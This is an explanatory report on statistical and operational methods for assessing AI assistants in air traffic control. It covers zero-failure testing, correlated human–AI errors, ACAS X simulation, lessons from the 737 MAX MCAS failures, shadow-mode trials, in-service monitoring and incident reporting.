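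Salako and Muhammad (2025) consider an assessor who wants about a 99% probability that software will handle its next 46 tasks correctly. If the assessor treats every failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, 4,602 trials without a failure are enough. A more cautious assessor, who specifies only how likely the failure probability is to fall in each of three ranges, needs about 47,000, even when those likelihoods match the first assessor's belief. Most of the evidence in the first calculation therefore came from the assumed shape of the distribution.

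The records must also give the type of each failure. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) examined a safety monitor that can fail by intervening needlessly or by failing to intervene. They found that a log that counts failures without giving their type can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to use it cautiously. For ISA, an unnecessary change of order and a missed conflict should be separate entries.

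Prior evidence may also come from another setting, such as a simulator or a different airport. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) works through an example in which the assessor starts with 80% confidence and expects the new setting to be no harder than the old one. After 200 clean scenarios in the new setting, confidence is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 clean scenarios from the old setting raises it only to about 90%, and adding more has almost no effect, because the assessor is still not certain that the old setting is a fair guide to the new one.

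An assessor can also make a smaller claim that covers a shorter period of service. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) notes that a new aircraft type does not need evidence for its whole lifetime on its first day. Airbus A320-series aircraft had made more than 62 million flights by 2014, whereas a type might make about 1,000 test flights before certification. Those test flights, together with confidence from the development process that the software may contain no faults, might be enough for the first six months of service with a small fleet. If those months pass without failure, they become evidence for the next six.

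### Modest targets and independent safeguards

The three billion hours apply to a system whose failure would by itself be catastrophic. An advisory tool may have a much easier target, because an error causes harm only if nothing else stops it. Littlewood and Strigini report that guidelines for the British nuclear industry barred anyone from assuming that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. Designers who needed a lower failure rate for the plant had to add separate protection.

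For ISA, showing a limit of one unsafe order in 1,000 changes requires about 3,000 clean trials. At 50 changes per session, that is 60 simulator sessions, which a well-funded project could manage. It would need more in practice, because changes within a session are not fully independent. Littlewood and Strigini stressed in 2011 that they had never proposed one numerical limit for all software. The failure rate that testers can demonstrate depends on the system, the budget and how much evidence the design allows them to collect.

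A safeguard then has to make up the difference, so it matters whether failures are independent. Butler and Finelli considered three versions of a program, written by separate teams, that vote on each answer. If each version fails once in a million executions and the failures are independent, two or more will fail together only about three times in a trillion. Testing each version to one in a million is feasible, so reaching the much lower combined rate seems to require almost no extra testing.

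John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran an experiment in which 27 separately written versions of one program each processed a million inputs. The versions failed on an average of 0.07% of inputs, and they failed together far more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this can happen even when the teams never communicate, because some inputs are harder than others. When one version fails, the input is probably a hard one, so the other versions are more likely than usual to fail on it too.

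A moderate amount of testing can't rule out such joint failures either. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the versions failed independently, they would fail together about once in ten billion hours, but they actually do so once in ten million. Testers could run the system for 100 years, see no joint failure, and wrongly conclude that the versions were independent. In their 1998 nuclear report, Littlewood and colleagues called claims of extremely high reliability "not believable" when they rest on complete independence.

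Backup software is still worth having. *Modelling software design diversity*, by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, found clear evidence that adding a second, different version of a program improves reliability, though how much is disputed. An independent spacing check for ISA would probably share fewer of ISA's errors than a second trained model would, because it would use simple rules rather than the same training data. Using a separate source of aircraft positions would help further.

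### When the controller and the AI fail on the same cases

The conditions that mislead ISA may also mislead the human controller, whom projects often count as the safeguard. The joint failure rate depends heavily on how often they mislead both.

Suppose ISA displays an unsafe order in 1 of every 1,000 changes. Suppose also that, averaged over all situations, a controller would miss an unsafe order 1% of the time. If the errors are independent, one unsafe order in 100,000 changes gets past both. Now suppose that 1% of situations are hard, perhaps because the wind is shifting and the radar picture is unreliable:

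| | Hard situations | Other situations | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of order changes | 1% | 99% | 100% |
| ISA displays an unsafe order | 9% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Controller would miss it | 50% | 0.5% | 1% |
| Both fail | 4.5% | 0.00005% | 0.045% |

The overall error rates of ISA and the controller are the same as before, but about one unsafe order in 2,200 changes now gets through, which is 45 times as many. A controller who would miss only 1% of errors across all situations misses 45% of the errors that ISA actually makes. In general,

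*P(both fail) = P(AI fails) × P(human fails) + covariance*

where the covariance measures how far the two failure probabilities rise and fall together from one situation to the next. Multiplying the two averages leaves this term out.

The term can also be negative, which would make failures rarer. If the situations that confuse ISA were easy for people, and controllers missed only 0.1% of errors there and slightly over 1% elsewhere, about one unsafe order in 520,000 would get through. Flying-school aircraft in clear weather might be such a case, because ISA leaves them out of its order but the controller can see them from the tower window. Designers can aim for a negative term by giving the controller information that ISA does not use.

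The controller's miss rate may also depend on how reliable ISA is. If developers reduced ISA's error rate tenfold, to one in 10,000, and controllers responded by checking less and missing 10% of errors instead of 1%, the rate of uncaught errors would not change. An assessor who assumed a constant miss rate would report a tenfold improvement.

Developers could estimate the joint risk without assuming independence by running ISA alone, at high speed, on millions of simulated order changes, then showing controllers in the simulator a random selection of the unsafe orders it produces. If controllers caught all of the first 300, the 95% upper limit on their miss rate for ISA's own errors would be 1%. Combined with a limit of 1 in 1,000 on ISA's errors, this would put the upper limit on the joint rate at about 1 in 100,000. Because each limit could be wrong 5% of the time, confidence in the joint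 limit would be at least 90% rather than 95%. Testing ISA and controllers together would take about 300,000 order changes with a controller present.

If only each controller's first, unexpected error counts, the 300 observations require 300 controllers, which is a serious obstacle. With 60 controllers, the limit on the miss rate would be 4.9%, and the joint figure about 1 in 20,000. That might be enough for a tool backed by a spacing check.

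### ACAS X and simulated encounters

The collision avoidance system ACAS X shows what developers can achieve with a good model of the operational profile. Like its predecessor TCAS, it warns pilots of nearby aircraft and tells them to climb or descend if a collision threatens. Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson explain in *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* that a computer optimises this advice against a "cost function", a score that penalises both dangerous encounters and unnecessary alerts. RTCA, an American standards organisation, accepted ACAS X as the next standard in September 2018, according to *Adaptive Stress Testing*.

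Flight tests could never have measured the effect of TCAS on collisions, because collisions are too rare. *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (Kuchar and Drumm, 2007) gives a rate of about one mid-air collision per 100 million flight hours for jet transport aircraft. Developers therefore skip the uneventful hours and simulate only encounters, the short periods in which two aircraft come close. Kuchar (2005) describes the accepted process as combining encounter modelling, fast simulation of millions of encounters, and analysis of how failures and other events affect the result.

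An encounter model is a statistical description of how aircraft behave when they come near each other. Researchers extract real encounters from radar records, measure features such as speed, turn rate and climb rate, and estimate how often each combination occurs. A computer can then generate new encounters with the same statistics. *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories* (2022) describes a model built from nine months of radar data covering much of the continental United States. The model also captures how air traffic control affects both aircraft at once, for instance by turning them away from each other.

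Simulations of collision avoidance systems use far larger samples than any trial with people. MIT Lincoln Laboratory generated 500,000 encounters to test an update of TCAS. For ACAS Xr, the version for helicopters and air taxis, NASA simulated about 3.5 million encounters with air taxis and similar aircraft, and about 7 million with uncrewed cargo aircraft. *ACAS X*, from the computing centre MGHPCC, describes "billions of virtual test flight hours" for the whole family of systems. The zero-failure bound for one failure in a billion hours requires a sample on that scale, but the developers are measuring how much the system reduces the danger, not trying to show that nothing ever goes wrong.

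Their main measure is the risk ratio:

*risk ratio = P(near mid-air collision with the system) ÷ P(near mid-air collision without it)*

Researchers simulate the same encounters with and without the system and count the near mid-air collisions, the very close passes that adaptive stress testing searches for. If a million encounters produce 10,000 of these without the system and 1,000 with it, the risk ratio is 0.1, a tenfold reduction. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* says that fewer than 10% of near mid-air collisions are actual collisions, and that the risk ratio is internationally accepted as a safety measure.

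A low ratio can hide harm that the system causes. *Estimating See and Be Seen Performance with an Airborne Visual Acquisition Model* (2023), a study of how well pilots avoid aircraft they can see, therefore divides the ratio into two parts. The "unresolved" part counts near-collisions that would have happened anyway, and the "induced" part counts those that the avoiding action created. If 900 of the 1,000 were unresolved and 100 induced, the two parts would be 0.09 and 0.01. A similar division would be useful in a trial of ISA, which could count the conflicts that ISA failed to prevent separately from those that arose because a controller followed its advice.

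The researchers deliberately generated more of the dangerous encounters than occur in reality, so they also weight each result by how common that encounter is in real traffic. The weighted sum for ISA uses the same principle.

With so many encounters, chance has little effect, since a count of 1,000 near-collisions has a 95% margin of only about 6% either way. The larger uncertainty is whether the encounter model matches real air traffic. Another report from MIT Lincoln Laboratory found in archived radar data that encounters with several aircraft at once were more frequent than expected. According to the report, nobody had previously used encounter models to analyse how TCAS handles them. If such encounters caused 5% of all near-collisions without the system, and their risk ratio were 0.5, the overall ratio would be 0.12 rather than 0.1. That error would be about three times the margin due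 to chance, and simulating more pairs of aircraft would not reduce it.

Some traffic hardly appears in the data. Aircraft without transponders do not report their altitude to radar, so Lincoln Laboratory represents them with aircraft that carry transponders and fly under visual flight rules. The laboratory compared the two groups and judged the substitute representative of conventional aircraft, but that comparison can't cover new kinds of drone that fly differently. A model of American traffic may also fit European airspace poorly, and any model becomes less accurate as traffic changes.

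The simulations also need a model of the pilot. NASA's pilot model follows ACAS Xr's instructions after a series of delays, which can initially add up to 19 seconds. Real pilots vary more, and some respond late, weakly or in the wrong direction. The simplification is still reasonable for ACAS X because it gives short instructions that pilots train to follow at once. ISA's controllers are harder to model because they have more ways to respond.

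## Evidence from service

Service can expose mistakes in a validation, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX. Before certification, Boeing had pilots respond in a simulator to a failure of the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), a flight control function, and concluded that crews would cope. Airline crews later met the same failure in service, and two aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. MCAS was conventional software, not AI, but Boeing tested it much as projects test AI assistants, with pilots, a simulator and a chosen scenario.

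### What the MCAS tests left out

Boeing added MCAS to improve the aircraft's handling when its nose was high relative to the oncoming air. MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. A high reading from either of two angle sensors could activate it, though only in manual flight with the flaps up. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later.

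The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reviewed Boeing's safety assessment in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). Boeing had assumed that pilots would readily recognise an unintended stabiliser movement, counter it at once and, if it continued, follow the procedure for a runaway stabiliser. That procedure includes cutting off the electric trim (the motor that moves the stabiliser). Boeing tested pilots' response in a simulator by moving the stabiliser at the rate and for the time that MCAS would move it. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn and the nose drop, and felt the control column become heavier.

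Boeing wanted to know how pilots would respond to the movement whatever its cause, so it did not simulate one. In both accidents the cause was a false reading from the left-hand sensor, about 20 degrees above the right-hand one on Lion Air flight 610 and 59 degrees above it on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302. The same false reading set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and produced alerts that the two pilots' airspeed and altitude displays disagreed. The airline crews had to interpret these warnings when the nose began to drop.

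Three crews faced the fault, including the one that flew the Lion Air aircraft on the flight before it crashed. On that earlier flight, the captain cut off the electric trim, switched it on again, saw the problem return, then cut it off for the rest of the flight and reached the destination. The crew on the next flight countered more than 20 nose-down movements in six minutes, the last few only partly. The Ethiopian crew apparently did cut off the trim, but the aircraft was already so far out of balance that they had to keep pulling on the column. Flight data suggest that the trim was on again shortly before the crash, when MCAS made its last movement. The NTSB found that the three crews responded differently from one another and that none responded as Boeing had assumed.

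The simulator result also influenced how reliable the design had to be. Boeing classified the failure as "major", a category for failures that reduce control or redundancy or add to the crew's workload. US guidance accepted a major failure about once in 100,000 flight hours, but a catastrophic one only about once in a billion. A favourable trial of one simplified scenario therefore supported a target up to 10,000 times less strict than the one for catastrophic failures.

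The NTSB recommended that manufacturers who assume an immediate and correct pilot response consider every alert that the failure could produce. It also asked the FAA to develop sound methods for testing such assumptions. In 2002, a joint study by the FAA and industry had already called for improvements.

A trial of ISA, the Alicante tower tool, could repeat the mistake if testers typed a wrong order into the display, because the controller could check it against a correct radar picture. In service, faulty radar data might both cause a wrong order and distort the controller's picture. Testers who plant errors should therefore corrupt the data at its source, so that it affects both ISA and the other displays.

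### AI tools already at airports

Pilots and controllers have hardly any AI assistants in service, so the nearest evidence comes from work on the ground. Flight Safety Foundation's *Safety Forum 2026 Report* (2026) describes AI as already supporting safety reporting and incident analysis in many organisations. HAIKU's tool for London Luton Airport is of this kind.

*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Future Aviation Safety Culture* (Kirwan, 2024) describes how the developers of the Luton tool hoped to use unsupervised learning, in which software looks for patterns without labelled examples, to connect incidents with their contributing factors. The software initially found no such patterns because the airport had too few incidents and its records were too varied. When the developers showed the data to operational staff at a meeting, the group soon spotted a pattern. The tool now presents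 the data in interactive dashboards, which staff use to review past incidents. The developers could later extend it to warn of likely incidents in real time, but that would give it more authority and require new evidence.

Stroeve and colleagues rate the Luton tool at TRL 7 (a prototype in real operations). CORDIS's list of project reports groups "Airport safety watch" with the low-readiness use cases that had only simple prototypes, so the higher rating probably reflects later development. The rating describes the tool's maturity, not its effect on safety.

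Two other airport examples involve ApronAI, a camera system from Assaia that watches aircraft during their stops at the terminal. According to Assaia's *real time safety alerts case study*, the system alerts the airport's operations centre to problems such as missing wheel chocks or an obstructed stand. A staff member then calls the ground crew. Passenger Terminal Today reports that Heathrow has deployed ApronAI at scale.

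| Tool | Exposure | Outcome | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luton dashboards | Safety staff at one airport; hours of use not reported | One incident pattern, found by staff and developers together | None reported |
| ApronAI safety alerts | Aircraft stands at one airport | Unsafe acts fell by more than 50%, by the vendor's count | No separate comparison group |
| ApronAI at Heathrow | Large-scale deployment | Better punctuality and use of gates, according to the vendor | None reported |

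The second row has the only safety figure, and it is hard to interpret. Ground crews may have worked more carefully because they knew they were on camera, which would be a benefit but would not require accurate AI. A change of season, staff or contractor could also have contributed. If ApronAI supplied the count as well as the alerts, the count would leave out any unsafe acts it failed to detect. Independent observers could check a random sample of the recordings, ideally from stands with and without alerts.

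Even a good comparison at Luton would take years. If the airport had 24 incidents of one kind a year and the dashboards reduced them to 18, four and a half years of records from before the change and about the same from after it would give only an even chance of a statistically significant result. Other safety work would also complicate the comparison, since six organisations at Luton already share the results of their safety culture surveys and meet every quarter to discuss improvements.

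Effects on capacity appear much sooner. In 2015, NATS began spacing Heathrow's arrivals by time instead of distance, which allows for headwinds. ITPro's *How AI is helping Heathrow's connected vision take flight* puts the gain from this conventional tool at a couple of extra flights an hour. An airport can measure a gain like that within weeks, long before it could detect a change in the risk of collision. Managers may therefore have good evidence of a tool's benefits before they know much about its dangers.

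### Shadow mode

Before anyone relies on an assistant, its developers can run it in "shadow mode", where it receives live data and logs its output without showing it to controllers. The SafeTeam Consortium describes its tool for en route controllers as running in a shadow environment. The UK regulator noted that the tool would need stronger protection against cyberattack once it joined live operations.

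In shadow mode, ISA's landing-time model would have to handle real winds, aircraft types and radar faults. The developers could compare the predicted and actual landing times for each arrival. They could also measure how often the data connection fails or an aircraft is missing from ISA's order.

The log would be less informative when ISA and the controller chose different orders. As with recorded traffic, the developers would have to simulate what would have happened under ISA's order. The log also can't show whether a controller would have noticed ISA's mistakes.

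Shadow mode better suits tools whose output has one right answer. ITPro describes NATS's plans to try AI at Heathrow, where low cloud can hide the runway from the 87-metre control tower. Controllers then depend on radar and leave longer gaps between aircraft, which reduces capacity by 20%. NATS was installing 20 high-resolution cameras to watch the traffic. If AI uses the pictures to judge whether an aircraft has left the runway, developers can check its answer against radar and count the errors.

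### Limited trials

The next step is to let controllers use the tool with real traffic, under restrictions. A first trial of ISA might take place in quiet hours and good visibility, with a second controller watching. Researchers could see how controllers use the advice and whether the blinking numbers distract them from the runway.

These restrictions exclude the conditions in which controllers would most want help. In an early study that Kirwan mentions, controllers thought the tower assistant (ISA) would be most useful when they were very busy. If they could switch it on freely, they would probably use it mainly at busy times. Hours with ISA might then have more go-arounds than hours without it, even if ISA was preventing some.

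A fairer trial would run ISA on randomly chosen days, but go-arounds are too rare for it to show an effect quickly. With 150 arrivals a day and three go-arounds per 1,000 approaches, a year-long trial with ISA off on half the days would produce about 82 go-arounds on those days. If ISA prevented a fifth of go-arounds, there would be about 66 on the other days, a difference that could easily arise by chance. The gap between aircraft would be a more useful measure because it can be recorded for every landing.

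The time needed to see a rare error depends on how often ISA runs. The table shows how long ISA would have to run for a 95% chance of at least one unsafe order. It assumes that ISA changes the order 100 times a day in shadow mode or full use, and ten times a day in a limited trial.

| Probability of an unsafe order, per change | Shadow mode or full use | Limited trial |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 30 days | 10 months |
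| 1 in 10,000 | 10 months | 8 years |
| 1 in 100,000 | 8 years | 82 years |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 82 years | 820 years |

Somebody also has to recognise the unsafe order when it appears. A limited trial is therefore useful mainly for finding common problems in how people use the tool. The 737 MAX was in airline service for about 17 months before its first accident, although many aircraft were flying by then. Rare failures of an assistant may likewise appear only after it is fully introduced.

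### Monitoring and withdrawal

Once an assistant is in service, the operator should monitor indicators that appear more often than accidents. For SafeTeam's en route tool, the UK regulator encourages continuous monitoring of indicators such as how many times controllers intervene, how long conflicts take to resolve and how often a sector becomes overloaded. The operator would use these figures in its safety reviews.

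An indicator is most useful if the operator decides in advance what result would lead to action. For example, shadow mode might show that ISA's landing time is wrong by more than 20 seconds for about ten of every 1,000 arrivals, or ten a week. The operator could decide to act if there are 20 or more such errors in a week. If the errors are independent and their rate hasn't changed, a week like that would occur by chance about once in five and a half years. If the true error rate doubled, the operator would have about an even chance of noticing in any given week.

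The same method would not work for unsafe orders that occur once in 100,000 changes. At 700 changes a week, ISA would display one about every two years and nine months, so the operator would need many years to notice that the rate had doubled. A better rule would be to suspend ISA after a single unexplained unsafe order and resume using it only when engineers have found the cause.

The response to the first MAX accident shows the risk of keeping a system in service while its main safeguard is in doubt. Nine days after the accident, the FAA ordered a flight manual change to describe the effects of a false sensor reading and tell pilots to use the existing runaway stabiliser procedure and leave the trim cut off. Safety still depended on crews choosing the right procedure while facing several alerts. The second accident followed four months later, and regulators around the world then grounded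 the aircraft.

Withdrawing an assistant also carries risks. If the airport has scheduled more flights because of ISA, controllers who are out of practice may suddenly have to handle the extra traffic without it. The withdrawal plan should therefore reduce the maximum number of arrivals, and controllers should practise working without ISA before they need to.

### Incident reports

Logs record what an assistant displayed but not why a controller believed it, so investigators also need reports from the people involved. In the United States, the FAA and NASA set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which largely protects people from penalties when they report their own mistakes. Europe collects reports of safety-related events in a system called ECCAIRS.

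Kirwan suggests in *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* that both systems will probably need new categories for AI. At present, an analyst might record a clearance based on a wrong ISA order simply as a controller's error. A useful AI category would include the tool's name and software version, whether it was on, what it advised, whether the user followed the advice, and how the problem was discovered. Analysts could then look for similar events at other airports, since a single airport may have too few to show a pattern, as the Luton developers found.

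Investigators' lists of causes also need revision. Many investigators use the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), which covers individual errors as well as supervision and organisational problems. Kirwan argues that broad terms such as "complacency" and "over-trust" are unlikely to capture how people and AI affect each other. For example, a controller who never looked at the radar would need a different remedy from one who looked but trusted ISA's explanation over it.

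Reports can omit the most important details. After the aircraft's last flight before the Lion Air accident, the captain told an engineer about the airspeed and altitude alerts and a warning light. Indonesian investigators later found that the maintenance log contained no record of the continuous stick shaker or the use of the runaway stabiliser procedure. The next crew therefore lacked information that might have helped them.

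AI may give people new reasons not to report errors. Kirwan's 2024 paper gives the example of a pilot who considered the AI's advice but preferred to rely on experience. Admitting this could cause the pilot trouble in court if an accident followed. European law protects honest reporting, but this may not reassure people while responsibility for AI errors remains unsettled. Others will not report an error because they never noticed it, or because it happens so often that it seems normal.

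A drop in reporting can look like an improvement in safety. If controllers reported 40 of 100 spacing errors in the year before ISA arrived and 20 of 100 in the year after, errors would appear to have halved. Reports can also rise without any increase in errors when a new AI category makes people more aware of a problem. An operator can estimate the reporting rate by comparing reports with automatic records. If radar shows 50 spacing errors and controllers reported 15 of them, the rate is 30%.

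Surveys can help to explain a fall in reporting. EUROCONTROL's safety culture questionnaire has 48 questions, some of which concern reporting and fair treatment after mistakes, and air traffic providers in 33 European states have used it. A provider could run it before and after introducing an assistant. Simpler reporting forms may also help. EASA's *AI for Safety Data Management* describes new ECCAIRS forms that fill in some details automatically and leave out questions that don't apply to the user's organisation. These forms save time but don't address the fear of being blamed.

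Good reports can also improve the next round of tests. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026) presents HaGen, a tool that uses a language model and ASRS reports to suggest new hazard scenarios. An expert reviews each suggestion before it enters any document used for certification. HaGen can combine known problems in new ways, but it will have little material on AI assistants until people report events that involve them.

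### Evidence that goes out of date

A long record of safe service comes from a particular version of a tool, used in the traffic of the time by people with a certain amount of experience. Lanzi and colleagues argue that certification should continue throughout a system's life instead of happening once. For an operator, this means checking which evidence still applies after each important change.

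Software updates are the easiest changes to notice. During development, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds. Pilots evaluated the revised function in a simulator in 2016, and Boeing concluded that the hazard classification could stay the same. Like the earlier tests, these left out the alerts that a faulty sensor would trigger.

An operator can compare two versions of an assistant by running the new one in shadow mode while controllers keep using the old one. If the versions of ISA disagreed on 2% of 100 daily changes, reviewers would have two cases a day to examine. They should look at the individual cases as well as the average accuracy, since an update that removes eight harmless errors and adds two dangerous ones would improve the average. They would also need to sample cases where the versions agree, because both may be wrong.

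Traffic can change while the software stays the same, for example when an airline brings in a new aircraft type or the airport alters its arrival routes. The operator can detect many of these changes in ISA's input data before they cause errors. For example, the operator might require a new check of the landing-time model when an aircraft type that was missing from the training data exceeds 1% of arrivals.

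Controllers' growing reliance on ISA is harder to see because it can grow without any change in the software or the traffic. If controllers catch nearly all of ISA's errors in the first few months, managers may conclude that the human check is dependable just as it begins to weaken. Operators can't test this by planting unsafe orders in live traffic, but they can plant them in controllers' yearly simulator sessions and track the detection rate over time.

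Staff turnover adds to the problem. Kirwan points out that experienced pilots can compare an AI's advice with what they learned without it, while future pilots may never have worked any other way. The same will be true of controllers. If every controller at Alicante had trained with ISA, researchers would have to find a comparison group of unaided controllers at another airport.
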